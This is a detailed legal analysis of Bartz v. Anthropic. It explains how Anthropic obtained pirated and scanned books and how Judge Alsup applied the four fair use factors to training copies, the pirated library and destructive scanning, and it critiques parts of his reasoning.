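# Bartz v. Anthropic: why Anthropic paid authors for pirated copies of their books but not for training on them

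## The lawsuit, the books and the law of fair use

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that three American authors brought in August 2024 against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Claude runs on large language models, programs that learn to write from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text, including text from the authors' books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that copying the books to train Claude was fair use, a defence in US law that permits some copying without a licence. He refused to extend the defence to the permanent library of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. He reached both results by treating training a model and building a library as different uses of the same books, each needing its own justification, and he found none for stocking the library with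 pirated copies.

Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, so the case never reached a trial verdict. Alsup's order does not expressly limit the training ruling to the books that Anthropic had paid for, and he did not decide that AI companies may train on bought books but not on pirated ones.

### The authors and their complaint

Andrea Bartz is a novelist and journalist in New York. Charles Graeber, also a New York journalist, wrote *The Good Nurse* and a book on cancer immunotherapy. Kirk Wallace Johnson, of Los Angeles, wrote *The Feather Thief* and two other non-fiction books, and founded a nonprofit that has helped resettle more than 2,500 Iraqi refugees. The three writers sued over nine of their books. Bartz's company and one belonging to Johnson and his spouse joined as plaintiffs in December 2024 because the two writers market their work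 through them.

Bartz, Graeber and Johnson (2024) alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* that Anthropic had taken pirated copies of their books, copied them again and fed them into its models. They also alleged that Claude now lets anyone produce, for little or nothing, the kind of text that writers would otherwise be paid for. They filed the case as a proposed class action for themselves and other authors in the same position. In a class action, a few plaintiffs represent everyone with the same claim once a judge has certified the class.

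When the plaintiffs filed their complaint, Anthropic had disclosed few of its sources. It had admitted using The Pile, a public dataset of more than 800 gigabytes that a nonprofit, EleutherAI, had put online for training language models. The Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books that an independent developer, Shawn Presser, had assembled. The plaintiffs therefore alleged that hundreds of thousands of books had been stolen. The court record later showed that there were more than seven million pirated copies.

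### How Anthropic got its books

Most of what the public knows about the copying comes from two orders that Alsup wrote in the summer of 2025. They are his fair use ruling of 23 June, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), and his *Order on Class Certification* (2025) of 17 July, both from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. No jury tested their account, and in the June order Alsup resolved disputed facts in the authors' favour. The download counts are fairly reliable, though, because he took them partly from Anthropic's own expert.

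Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That January or February, Ben Mann, a cofounder, made the company's first download. It was Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew had been compiled without permission. Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

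To get more books, Mann turned to torrenting in June 2021, because the US government was shutting down pirate sites that ran from a central server. Torrenting downloads a file in pieces from many other users' computers. Mann used it to copy at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen). He also downloaded LibGen's catalogue, which listed titles, authors and ISBNs.

The third collection came from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi, a copy of the pirate site Z-Library. Other people had created Z-Library by copying LibGen and building on it. The FBI closed Z-Library too, but by then someone had duplicated it. When Mann saw that the mirror was ready to torrent, he messaged his colleagues "just in time!", and one of them answered "zlibrary my beloved". The engineers compared the seven million files on offer with the five million they already had, and in July 2022 they downloaded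 only the two million or so that were missing from their LibGen set.

These are counts of copies, and the number of distinct books is lower. Anthropic's expert looked for 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each of the three collections. When Anthropic estimated its possible damages, it used a figure of five million unique works.

Over the next two years the company became convinced that books were the cheapest way to build a first-rate model, but staff grew "not so gung ho about" training on pirated copies, "for legal reasons". When Anthropic stopped training on them, its models took what an internal document called a "performance hit". The company kept the pirated files and looked for other books of equal quality to make up the loss.

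In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". That spring he sent, in Alsup's words, "an email or two" to major publishers to ask about licensing their books for AI training, but he let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept going, because another large technology company soon signed such a deal with a major publisher.

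Turvey's team wrote instead to book distributors and retailers about buying print copies in bulk. Amodei and the head of training had already discussed what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen and how likely any given title was to be for sale, so the pirated collection had become something like a list of books to buy. An internal planning document called the scheme Project Panama and described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". The next line was "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, reproduces both passages from a Washington Post report on unsealed court filings. Another excerpt, in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions*, puts the spending at tens of millions of dollars within about a year.

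Anthropic used the money to buy millions of books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned each book into a searchable PDF and threw the paper away.

Anthropic kept its pirated and scanned files together in an internal store that employees called a "research library" or "generalized data area" and that this account will call the central library. The plan was to "store everything forever". To train a model, engineers copied a subset of the library and left the originals where they were. Some books in the library were never used to train a model. All nine of the authors' own titles were among the scanned books, and six were also among the pirated ones.

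### The reproduction right and the fair use defence

US copyright gives the owner of a book several separate exclusive rights, including the rights to make copies, to prepare adaptations such as films and translations, and to distribute copies to the public. The authors relied only on the first, called the reproduction right. They told the court that they were not alleging that Anthropic had infringed their right to prepare adaptations. They also did not claim that Claude had ever shown a user text that infringed their books.

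So the case was about copies that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw. Such copies can still infringe copyright. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a dispute over video games, the federal appeals court for the western states held that copying at an intermediate stage may infringe whether or not the finished product does. Anthropic therefore needed a defense for every download, every scan and every working copy made during training, and it argued fair use.

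Judges developed the doctrine case by case, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The text, under the heading *Limitations on exclusive rights* in the US Code (2008), mentions criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as typical examples. It then tells courts to consider four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. Campbell's prints its label to sell soup, while Andy Warhol painted the label to comment on consumer culture.
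2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** A novel gets more protection than a factual report, and an unpublished manuscript more than a published book.
3. **The amount taken**, measured against the whole work and against what the purpose requires. A parodist may borrow enough of a song for listeners to recognise the target.
4. **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** Photocopies that a teacher hands out in class may take the place of sales.

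Courts weigh the four factors together, so a copier can lose on one and still win overall. Alsup ruled for Anthropic on the training copies, counting the second factor against it and the other three in its favour. Much of the argument in any fair use case is about the first factor, especially whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.

The leading authority on that question is the US Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later she licensed one picture to Vanity Fair for $400, as a reference for a Warhol illustration that would run in a single issue. Warhol made the illustration and then made 15 more works from the same photograph without telling her. When Prince died in 2016, the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed one of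 them, an orange silkscreen, to the publisher Condé Nast for the cover of a tribute magazine. Condé Nast paid the foundation $10,000, but Goldsmith received nothing.

The justices held by seven votes to two that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. They ruled only on the 2016 licence, where the silkscreen served the same purpose as the photograph, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and the foundation was paid for it. The majority expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the prints, and it suggested that the analysis might change if the same image ran in an art magazine beside an article about Warhol. Copying that is fair for one purpose may therefore be unfair for another. The majority also said that the inquiry is objective, meaning that a court looks at what the copier did with the work, and the copier's private intentions do not settle the matter.

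Alsup built his order on this method. He reasoned that a judge has to know how many uses there are before applying the four factors to any of them. Sometimes there is only one, as when Google's image search made thumbnails of pictures from websites solely to point people to the full-sized originals. The Google Books cases involved several uses of the same scans, including a search tool, copies for readers with print disabilities and a backup in case the paper books were lost.

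Anthropic said it had copied the authors' books for one use, training. The authors said there were at least two, since the company had first built a vast library of potentially useful material and then trained particular models on selections from it. If training was the only use, any justification for it would also cover the downloads, whereas a library kept as a separate use needed its own justification. Alsup sided with the authors, largely because Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, which he took to mean that it had another reason for keeping them.

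Anthropic later accused Alsup of splitting the case in two on his own initiative. That accusation is hard to sustain because, as Alsup pointed out in his August *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), Anthropic had itself described the authors as arguing that the downloading was a "standalone act of infringement" and had filed a brief to rebut them.

The Authors Guild, a professional body for American writers, also objected to Alsup's reading of the Warhol decision. It argued in its response to the ruling, *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, that the Supreme Court had made transformation a matter of degree, which a judge must weigh against the commercial nature of the use. The objection has some merit. Alsup followed the Supreme Court's instruction to separate the uses but gave less attention to its instruction to weigh transformation against commercial use. He discussed Anthropic's commercial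 motive in relation to the scanned books, but did not weigh it in his first-factor analysis of the training copies, although Claude was by then earning more than a billion dollars a year.

### What the June order could and could not decide

Anthropic got permission to seek summary judgment early, and it filed its motion on 27 March 2025, before Alsup had decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge may give when the undisputed facts allow only one legal result. The company argued that its use of the books was "transformative in the extreme", Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Says ‘Fair Use’ Dooms Authors’ AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Fair use is well suited to this procedure because the final question is a legal one for the judge, and a jury is needed only if the parties disagree about the underlying facts.

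Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic had to prove it. Anthropic had also asked for summary judgment, which meant it had to win on the authors' version of any disputed facts. Alsup therefore assumed that the trained models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, that Claude would bring about an explosion of competing works, and that a market in training licences could develop. He still ruled for Anthropic on training.

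The Authors Guild also objected that Alsup ruled before the parties had finished gathering evidence, especially of harm to the value of authors' work. More evidence of competition from machine-written books would probably not have changed his mind, since he had already assumed there would be such competition and held that copyright law does not protect authors from it. He and the Guild disagree about what counts as harm, and an appeals court could have settled that without more evidence.

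On the pirated books, the same rules worked against Anthropic. The company argued that it had needed all the downloads for training, but it would not show which of them it had trained on. It told the authors that it could not count its copies. In April 2025 it took back a spreadsheet it had already handed over, which listed the contents of various training sets. Alsup held these gaps against the company. He also declined to rule on copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because he had too little evidence about them.

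Alsup denied Anthropic's motion for summary judgment on the pirated library. This meant that Anthropic had failed to win early, but not that the authors had won. They had not asked for summary judgment themselves, and Alsup noted at the end of the June order that if they had, he would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favour instead of theirs.

Alsup's own wording made it unclear whether he had already found Anthropic liable for the pirated copies. He announced a trial on those copies "and the resulting damages", which the Authors Guild took to mean that only the amount remained open. A month later, in the July class order, he wrote that his earlier ruling "makes clear that Anthropic is liable for all pirated copies". Anthropic quoted the phrase when it asked the appeals court to review the class certification. In the August order, Alsup explained that Anthropic would have every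 opportunity to prove its defence at trial, where a jury would find the facts and he would decide from them whether the copying was fair. This is the sounder account of where the case stood, because it is his last statement on the subject and the only one of the three that fits a motion filed by Anthropic alone. The July sentence is still good evidence of how he rated the company's chances.

The training ruling was also limited, because Alsup made it before he had certified any class and other authors were not parties to it. In August he described it as a win for Anthropic against the named plaintiffs.

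Anthropic wanted to appeal the question of the pirated library immediately and asked Alsup to pause the case in the meantime. He refused, writing that the appeals judges should have a full trial record and not just the company's "self-serving and sanitized declarations". He kept the 1 December 2025 trial date he had set at the start of the case. The two sides settled a few months before that date, so Anthropic never had to show a jury what it had done with the pirated books, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' two lead law firms.

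## The copies made to train Claude

### From the library to the model

Before training a model, Anthropic's engineers chose which books in the central library to use. They checked each book's language, its subject and whether its author was famous, sometimes with software and sometimes by opening the file. Then they trained models on more, fewer or different books and compared the results. Over time the company came to value books like the plaintiffs' highly, because Claude's customers wanted it to write as well as the plaintiffs did. The company wanted "good writing" that "an editor would approve of", according to one exhibit.

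In the June order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup listed four kinds of copy that Anthropic made of each book it chose:

1. A working copy, which engineers took from the library and put in the training set.
2. A cleaned copy, without headers, footers, page numbers and other repetitive text. Engineers could also drop duplicate books at this stage.
3. A tokenized copy. Software reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study", and turned short runs of characters into numbers called tokens. The training process then copied these strings of numbers over and over.
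4. A "compressed" copy, which the authors said stayed inside the finished model.

Anthropic denied that the compressed copy existed. In its motion for summary judgment, Anthropic (2025) said that a model starts with random numerical settings. Training adjusts them over roughly a million billion billion calculations until they capture how words relate to one another, for example that "dog" is closer to "puppy" than to "smartphone". Only those numbers remain after training, the company said, and "the corpus itself is not stored in the model". It called memorisation a defect, because a model that memorises is worse at handling new material, and said its engineers scrambled some sequences of text largely to prevent it.

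The authors had evidence to the contrary. Their expert said that a finished model could recite the books it had trained on. They also submitted an exhibit containing the claim that the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Alsup assumed that the authors were right, as the rules of summary judgment required.

### Memorisation without an output claim

That assumption did not help the authors, because Alsup treated the copy inside the model like the other three, as a copy Anthropic made internally for training. He wrote that if training reasonably required copies "within the LLM or otherwise", those copies had the same transformative purpose as the training itself.

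Alsup also relied on the fact that none of these copies reached a reader. Anthropic's software sits between users and the model, screening what users type and what the model sends back. Alsup took his description of these filters from the authors' own expert. He compared them to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book any one user could see, which kept its search tool from becoming a free way to read books.

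The authors did not dispute any of this. Their lawyer had told the court at an earlier hearing that this was not an output case, meaning that they did not claim Claude had given users infringing text. Alsup used this point under three of the four fair use factors. It helped show that training had a different purpose from publishing, it made copying whole books "especially reasonable", and it meant that Claude had not replaced the authors' books with copies. He wrote twice that infringing outputs would have made this a different case, and that the authors could bring that case if the facts changed.

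So the ruling protects a company whose model has memorised text if a filter keeps that text from reaching users. It is much less help to a company whose filters fail. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download would also struggle to rely on this part of the order, since users would run the model without the company's filtering software.

Alsup's reasoning also has a gap. He excused copies that training "reasonably required", but Anthropic said it tried to avoid memorisation, and it is hard to call an unwanted side effect a requirement. He did not have to address this, because the authors said that Anthropic had meant the models to memorise, and Anthropic said that the models stored no copies at all. Evidence that models memorise books by accident would fit neither account and would have made the question harder.

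A group of music publishers that sued Anthropic in 2023 does object to Claude's outputs, so Judge Eumi Lee has to examine them in a way that Alsup did not. The publishers' *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) accuses Anthropic of copying 499 works both in training and in the text that Claude produces. Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seemed open to the idea that training on lyrics is fair use, Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

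### Is training like reading?

The first factor is the purpose of the use. Anthropic argued that a language model can do things a book can't, such as write code or draft a clinical trial report. Alsup agreed that the purpose was different, because Anthropic had used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text so that the model could reply to new text. He called this use "spectacularly" transformative.

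The authors were the first to compare training to reading. They said that using a book to train a model is like using it to teach a person to read and write, and that authors should be able to refuse permission for that or charge for it. The argument has some force, because people buy books partly to learn from them, and under the Supreme Court's Warhol decision a copier whose use shares the original's purpose has a harder time showing fair use.

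Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. People may have to pay to get hold of a book, he wrote, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

The authors also argued that Anthropic wanted its models to absorb the creative expression in their books, not just facts and grammar. Copyright protects that expression but leaves the underlying facts and ideas free for anyone to use. The evidence about how the company chose its books supports the authors' claim, and Alsup accepted it.

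He thought this was the same argument again. Someone could read the modern classics for their style, memorise them and imitate a blend of their best writing without infringing copyright. Claude had learned grammar, composition and style from thousands of works, but it had not reproduced for the public any one book's creative elements, or even a single author's recognisable style.

This answer leaves out a legal difference between people and models. Someone who memorises a novel has not made a copy of it in the legal sense, because the Copyright Act defines copies as material objects. Alsup assumed that the models did contain copies. His comparison explains why Claude's prose does not infringe, but the authors had never claimed that it did and were suing over the copies inside Anthropic.

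Older software cases, which Anthropic cited at length, offer better support for treating those copies as fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade copied Sega's code to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and the appeals court held that this was fair use. But the precedent is an imperfect fit, because Accolade wanted technical details that copyright does not protect, whereas Anthropic, on the facts that Alsup assumed, wanted good writing.

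Finally, the authors said that computers should not be allowed to do everything people may do. They pointed to *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a judge had rejected the fair use defence of Ross, a company that trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a rival service. Alsup replied that Ross's tool did not write anything and did the same job as Westlaw. An appeals court later ruled against Ross too. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had a very similar purpose to Westlaw's and aimed to compete with it directly.

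Alsup preferred *White v. West* (2014), a ruling in favour of fair use. He presented its facts as similar to those of an AI tool that trains on legal documents and then writes new ones. The comparison is a stretch, because the publisher in *White* had copied lawyers' briefs to make them searchable, as Anthropic's own motion describes it, and the case involved no tool that wrote new text.

He therefore had no precedent for treating text-generating software as a reader, and he did not really explain why the law should treat it that way. He could have answered more simply that Section 107 requires courts to consider a use's purpose and effect, and does not distinguish between people and machines. But that would not have settled the matter, because a machine's effect on the market may be far larger than a person's.

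### Whole books, chosen for their writing

The second factor, the nature of the work, went against Anthropic. The company argued that the books were already published and that it was using them for a transformative purpose. Alsup agreed that published books get less protection, but all nine books contained creative expression, and he accepted that Anthropic had chosen them for that expression. He gave the factor little weight because he thought its main use was to help in judging the others.

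The third factor is the amount taken. Anthropic had copied entire books, which normally counts against a copier. But Alsup followed the Google Books ruling, which gives most weight to how much of a work reaches the public in a form that could compete with the original. No part of the books had reached the public in that form.

He thought the authors had a stronger point in saying that Anthropic did not need their books. He accepted that it could have trained on other books, or on no books at all. It would have had to pay for staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and more electricity for extra rounds of training. He also accepted that someone who copies a work they could have done without needs "a particularly compelling justification".

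Alsup found that justification in the amount of text a model needs. Everyone agreed that Anthropic needed billions of words to train one. That would mean millions of books if it used only books, or hundreds of thousands if books were a small part of the mix. He wrote that the copying had to be reasonably necessary, which is a lower bar than strictly necessary. If a company reasonably needs that many works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using any other.

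This reasoning makes the defence easier for a company that copies more. An author can never win by showing that a model would have been just as good without her book, because the same is true of nearly every book in the set. It also lets a company copy to save money, since the alternatives Alsup mentioned were just more expensive. Yet he refused to accept "Anthropic's pocketbook and convenience" as a reason for building the pirated library. He treated the two differently because he found training transformative and the library not, so his answer on the third factor depends heavily on his answer on the first.

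### Competing books and lost licences

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the authors' books. Claude had not given anyone a copy, so it had not replaced sales directly. The authors said that training would still hurt them by filling the market with competing books and depriving them of licence fees.

#### The schoolchildren comparison

Anthropic said there was no evidence that anyone used Claude instead of reading the plaintiffs' books, or that books written with Claude competed with theirs. Alsup nevertheless assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, including new accounts of the same events and new fiction, but he held that this made no difference. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same result. Copyright law exists to encourage original writing, and it does not protect authors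 from competition.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court objected that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets a single person generate competing works. He was right about the comparison. A class of thirty children might produce one or two novelists, decades later, and teaching them doesn't require the school to copy millions of books, as training a model does.

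But Alsup's legal point doesn't depend on the comparison to schoolchildren. Andrea Bartz has no claim against another novelist whose thriller draws readers away from her, unless that novelist copied her expression. The hard question is whether that should change when the rival book comes from a machine that someone built by copying hers.

The wording of section 107 helps the authors here. It requires courts to consider the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of the copyrighted work", and it does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies. If training on a book lowers the book's value by producing thousands of substitutes, that is an effect of the use in the ordinary sense of the words.

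Alsup's view has support from the Supreme Court, which said in *Warhol* that the fourth factor is about market substitution. *Sega v. Accolade* also supports him, because Accolade copied Sega's code and went on to sell games for Sega's console. But Accolade was one company with its own games to sell, so the case is of little help in judging a machine that could supply whole genres.

Alsup's rule works for ordinary rivalry between writers, but it is less convincing here, because he assumed there would be an explosion of competing works and then gave it no weight. He could have counted it as a harm and still found that the other factors outweighed it. As the Authors Guild complained, he also didn't discuss the damage to writers' reputations when an AI gets their work wrong or attributes it to someone else.

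#### The market for training licences

The authors also said they were losing the chance to sell licences for AI training. If AI companies may use books without asking, few will pay for permission.

Anthropic's main reply was that the argument is circular. Anyone who makes fair use of a work could have paid the copyright owner a fee instead, so if courts counted the lost fee as harm, the fourth factor would weigh against every fair use. Anthropic cited appeals court decisions holding that owners cannot claim the market for a transformative use, including one from the court that would have heard an appeal in this case.

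Anthropic also argued that a workable licensing market could never develop. Even if it signed 1,000 book licences every day, it would need more than 2.7 years to reach a million. By its estimate of 100,000 tokens per licence, a million licences would provide 100 billion tokens, or about 77 billion words at 1.3 tokens per word. Anthropic said it needed many trillions of words, and the licences would supply less than 4 per cent of even two trillion.

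The sum is based on Anthropic licensing books one at a time, but a large publisher might license thousands in a single contract. Anthropic answered that some publishers did not hold the necessary rights, that others offered too little on poor terms, and that the plaintiffs' own publishers had offered it nothing. It said it had "broadly explored" licensing. Alsup, reading the evidence in the authors' favour, found that Anthropic had let the talks lapse.

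Alsup assumed, without deciding, that a market in training licences could develop, because the evidence could support either side. He then held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit that market. The authors had cited earlier cases in which courts counted lost licence fees. Alsup said that those cases involved uses the law reserves to the copyright owner, and that training was not such a use.

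This is also circular, because whether the law reserves training to the owner depends on whether training is fair use, which the four factors are supposed to decide. Alsup had already found training transformative under the first factor. He relied on that finding to rule out the lost fees under the fourth, then counted the fourth as a further reason to find fair use.

One way to avoid the circularity is to ask whether people already buy and sell such licences. The Authors Guild says they do, and accused Alsup of ignoring a market that had already developed. The RIAA, the record industry's trade body, also argued in the music publishers' case that a working market for licensing music to train AI already exists, and that this removes the danger of circularity (*Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2026).

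Another brief in that case, from AAP, N/MA, STM, and the Authors Guild (2026), cites a forecast that the market for AI training datasets will grow from $2.62 billion in 2024 to $18.47 billion by 2034. Because the forecast covers training data in general, it is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for the right to train on a novel.

Actual licence sales would make the authors' loss less speculative, but a judge would still have to decide whether owners are entitled to charge for training. Companies sometimes pay for things they could lawfully take, if only to avoid being sued, and Anthropic suggested that this might explain some of the deals. Alsup decided that owners were not entitled to charge. He had good support in earlier rulings, but his decision depended on his finding that training is transformative, and he should have given the lost licences some weight apart from that finding.

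Anthropic also argued that Claude's benefits to the public outweighed any lost fees. It said the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time for producing clinical reports from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. Alsup did not rely on examples like this under the fourth factor, but in his overall assessment he called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes".

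### Does the ruling cover pirated books?

Many summaries say that Alsup approved training only on books that Anthropic had obtained lawfully. Examples include *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells's case tracker, and *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*, by the law firm Merchant & Gould.

The order contains no such limit. Alsup granted summary judgment "that the training use was a fair use", and in weighing the factors he wrote that the copies used to train specific models were justified. He did not restrict either statement to purchased books. Under the first, third and fourth factors, he discussed purchased and pirated books separately for the library copies, but he discussed the training copies as a single group.

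That group included copies of pirated books. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. The evidence he cited in a footnote mentions at least two portions of LibGen and six of PiLiMi, along with at least three portions of the scanned books. In his August order, he again said that Anthropic had copied "subsets" of the pirated works for training, though he still did not know which ones. Anthropic has said that it kept the LibGen and PiLiMi files out of its commercially released models, but the June ruling also covered other models.

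Other readers also did not take the training ruling to be limited to purchased books. The Authors Guild, which had reason to want a narrow ruling, wrote that Alsup had approved training on books "however obtained". The US Copyright Office summarised the ruling without restricting it to purchased books. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* did the same, reporting that training on copyrighted works was fair use.

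Alsup never wrote that a training copy becomes unlawful because its source was pirated, though two of his remarks make the narrower version understandable. He wrote that readers may have to pay to get hold of a book in the first place. He also doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, even if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it. But the second remark was about the downloaded copy, and he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis. He also did not say outright that training on pirated books is fair use, so a later judge could still treat the question as open.

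Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief* was in all three pirated collections and among the scanned books. If an engineer downloaded it from LibGen for the library and later copied that file into a training set, the training copy would be fair use under Alsup's order, but Anthropic could still be liable for the download.

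## The print books Anthropic bought and scanned

Anthropic made its other copy of *The Feather Thief* by scanning a print book it had bought. Alsup ruled that this kind of scanning was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. On that reasoning, a scan would have been lawful even if Anthropic had never trained a model on it.

### Buying, cutting and scanning

Besides distributors and retailers, Anthropic bought books from libraries, online second-hand sellers and used bookshops such as the Strand in New York, according to the online literary magazine Literary Hub. The company meant to buy each book only once, so its buyers worked from a database of titles it wanted and did not yet have, according to the July class order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

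The proposal sent to scanning companies called for scanning between 500,000 and two million books in six months, which is more than 2,700 a day even at the lower figure. Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) quotes a description of the method, in which a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" slices the books and high-speed scanners copy the pages. People in the trade call this destructive scanning. It is quick because a machine can feed the loose sheets, so nobody has to turn the pages of a bound book.

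The PDFs of paperbacks included the front and back covers. Anthropic made its own catalogue of the files. The scanning companies may have made extra copies, but neither side raised the point and Alsup did not rule on it.

### One copy in place of another

The authors objected to Anthropic turning the print books into digital files without permission, but not to how it had acquired them.

Under section 109(a) of the Copyright Act, someone who buys a book may lend it, resell it or throw it away without asking the copyright owner. Lawyers call this the first sale doctrine. It does not let the buyer make another copy, so Anthropic still needed a fair use defence for the scans.

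Anthropic argued that the scans were fair use because they were a necessary step in training. It relied on the Google Books cases, in which the federal appeals court in New York let Google and several university libraries scan millions of books to build search tools. At a hearing in May 2025, Alsup asked whether that court had expressly approved the original copying. Anthropic (2025) replied in a supplemental brief the next day that the court had. In both cases, the court ruled against the Authors Guild, which had urged it to judge the scanning separately from the search tools. The Guild had called scanning a "mechanical conversion", no more transformative than photocopying, and argued that every digital copy "represents a lost sale".

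Alsup treated the library as a separate use, so he gave a narrower reason in his June ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic had bought its print copies "fair and square" and could keep them in its library permanently. It replaced each one with a digital copy that took up less space and was easier to search, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received the files. Alsup therefore treated each scan as he would have treated the paper book it replaced. His separate ruling on training covered any copies that engineers later made from the scans to train models.

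#### Microfilm, videotape and Google's scanners

Employees of the oil company Texaco photocopied articles from scientific journals in the company library to keep in their offices. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1992), Judge Pierre Leval held that this was not fair use, but he remarked that copying an article onto microfilm to save space might have been transformative. The appeals court made a similar remark when it upheld his decision. Alsup relied on both remarks, but they are weak support because Texaco lost and each court was only describing what might have been true on different facts.

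*Sony v. Universal* (1984), often called the Betamax case, is stronger authority. The Supreme Court held that people could record a television programme at home to watch it later. They took nothing that the copyright owner had a right to control, and the justices expected most of them not to pass the tapes on. Anthropic also kept its copies to itself, though it was a business, unlike the home viewers.

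Alsup took his point about searching from the Google Books decision, in which Leval, by then an appeals judge, had held that digitising a book to reveal information about it was transformative. Alsup reasoned that being able to find a word in a book concerns information about the book, that the shelf space it needs concerns the physical object, and that neither is part of what the author created.

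He contrasted this with Napster, the music-sharing service. Its defenders said users were only "space-shifting", or moving music they already owned to a more convenient place. The appeals court rejected that defence because the service also let users share the files with strangers.

Alsup compared the cases by counting copies. The copying in *Texaco*, *Sony* and Google Books added at least one copy to the total, and Napster added millions. Anthropic's scanning added none, so he called it "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in the first three.

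Counting copies is a sensible way to judge whether copying does any harm, but the count has little bearing on whether a use is transformative, which depends on its purpose. A digital book in a company library serves much the same purpose as a print one, so Alsup was using "transformative" here to mean something close to "harmless".

Alsup's account of the purpose is also strained. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on books because it wanted their text for training, as it told him, not because it wanted to save storage space. In his defence, the test under *Warhol* is what a copier did with a work, and Anthropic did keep the scans in a searchable library, where some of its engineers wanted to look up individual books.

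### How the four factors came out

Alsup found that the first factor strongly favoured Anthropic. He accepted that Anthropic was a commercial company and had benefited from the scanning, but thought this mattered little unless it had exploited something the law reserves to authors. The second factor counted slightly against Anthropic, as it had for the training copies. The third favoured Anthropic, because replacing a book requires copying all of it and no surplus copy remained afterwards.

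The judge called the fourth factor, the effect on the market, neutral for the scans, though he had found that it favoured Anthropic for the training copies. In both cases he assumed losses but held that they did not count. He did not explain why the results differed. Perhaps he was more uneasy about lost sales of the authors' own books than about competition from new ones.

The ruling resolved nearly everything in dispute about three of the nine books in the lawsuit. Anthropic had scanned Andrea Bartz's *We Were Never Here* and *The Spare Room* and Johnson's *The Fishermen and the Dragon* but had not pirated them, so a jury would have no download to consider. In July, Alsup also refused to certify a class for copyright owners of scanned books.

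### Lost sales, higher prices and leaks

Alsup assumed that if Anthropic had not been allowed to scan print books, it would have bought digital copies from the authors, and that they could have charged more for these than for print. He still gave the lost money no weight. He quoted *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), in which the Supreme Court said that nothing in the Constitution's copyright clause suggests a right "to divide markets" or to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* welcomed this part of the ruling, saying that a missed chance to license a book at a higher price does not defeat fair use.

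*Kirtsaeng* is not a complete answer to the authors' argument, though, because it was about a student who resold textbooks that the publisher had printed and sold abroad. He had not made any copies. Anthropic had made millions, and the Act does reserve the right to make copies to authors. Alsup's better answer was that this was an "unusual situation" in which one copy entirely replaced another.

He also considered the other rights a format change might affect. He did not think a scan was an adaptation, because it does not add or remove creative material as a translation or an abridgement does. Anthropic also had not distributed the scans.

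The authors' remaining objection was that digital files are much easier to pass on than paper books, so every company that scans its books puts authors' sales at risk. Alsup replied that extensive evidence-gathering had turned up "no inkling" that Anthropic meant to share the files or was unable to protect them from outsiders. If copies did leak, the authors could sue over those.

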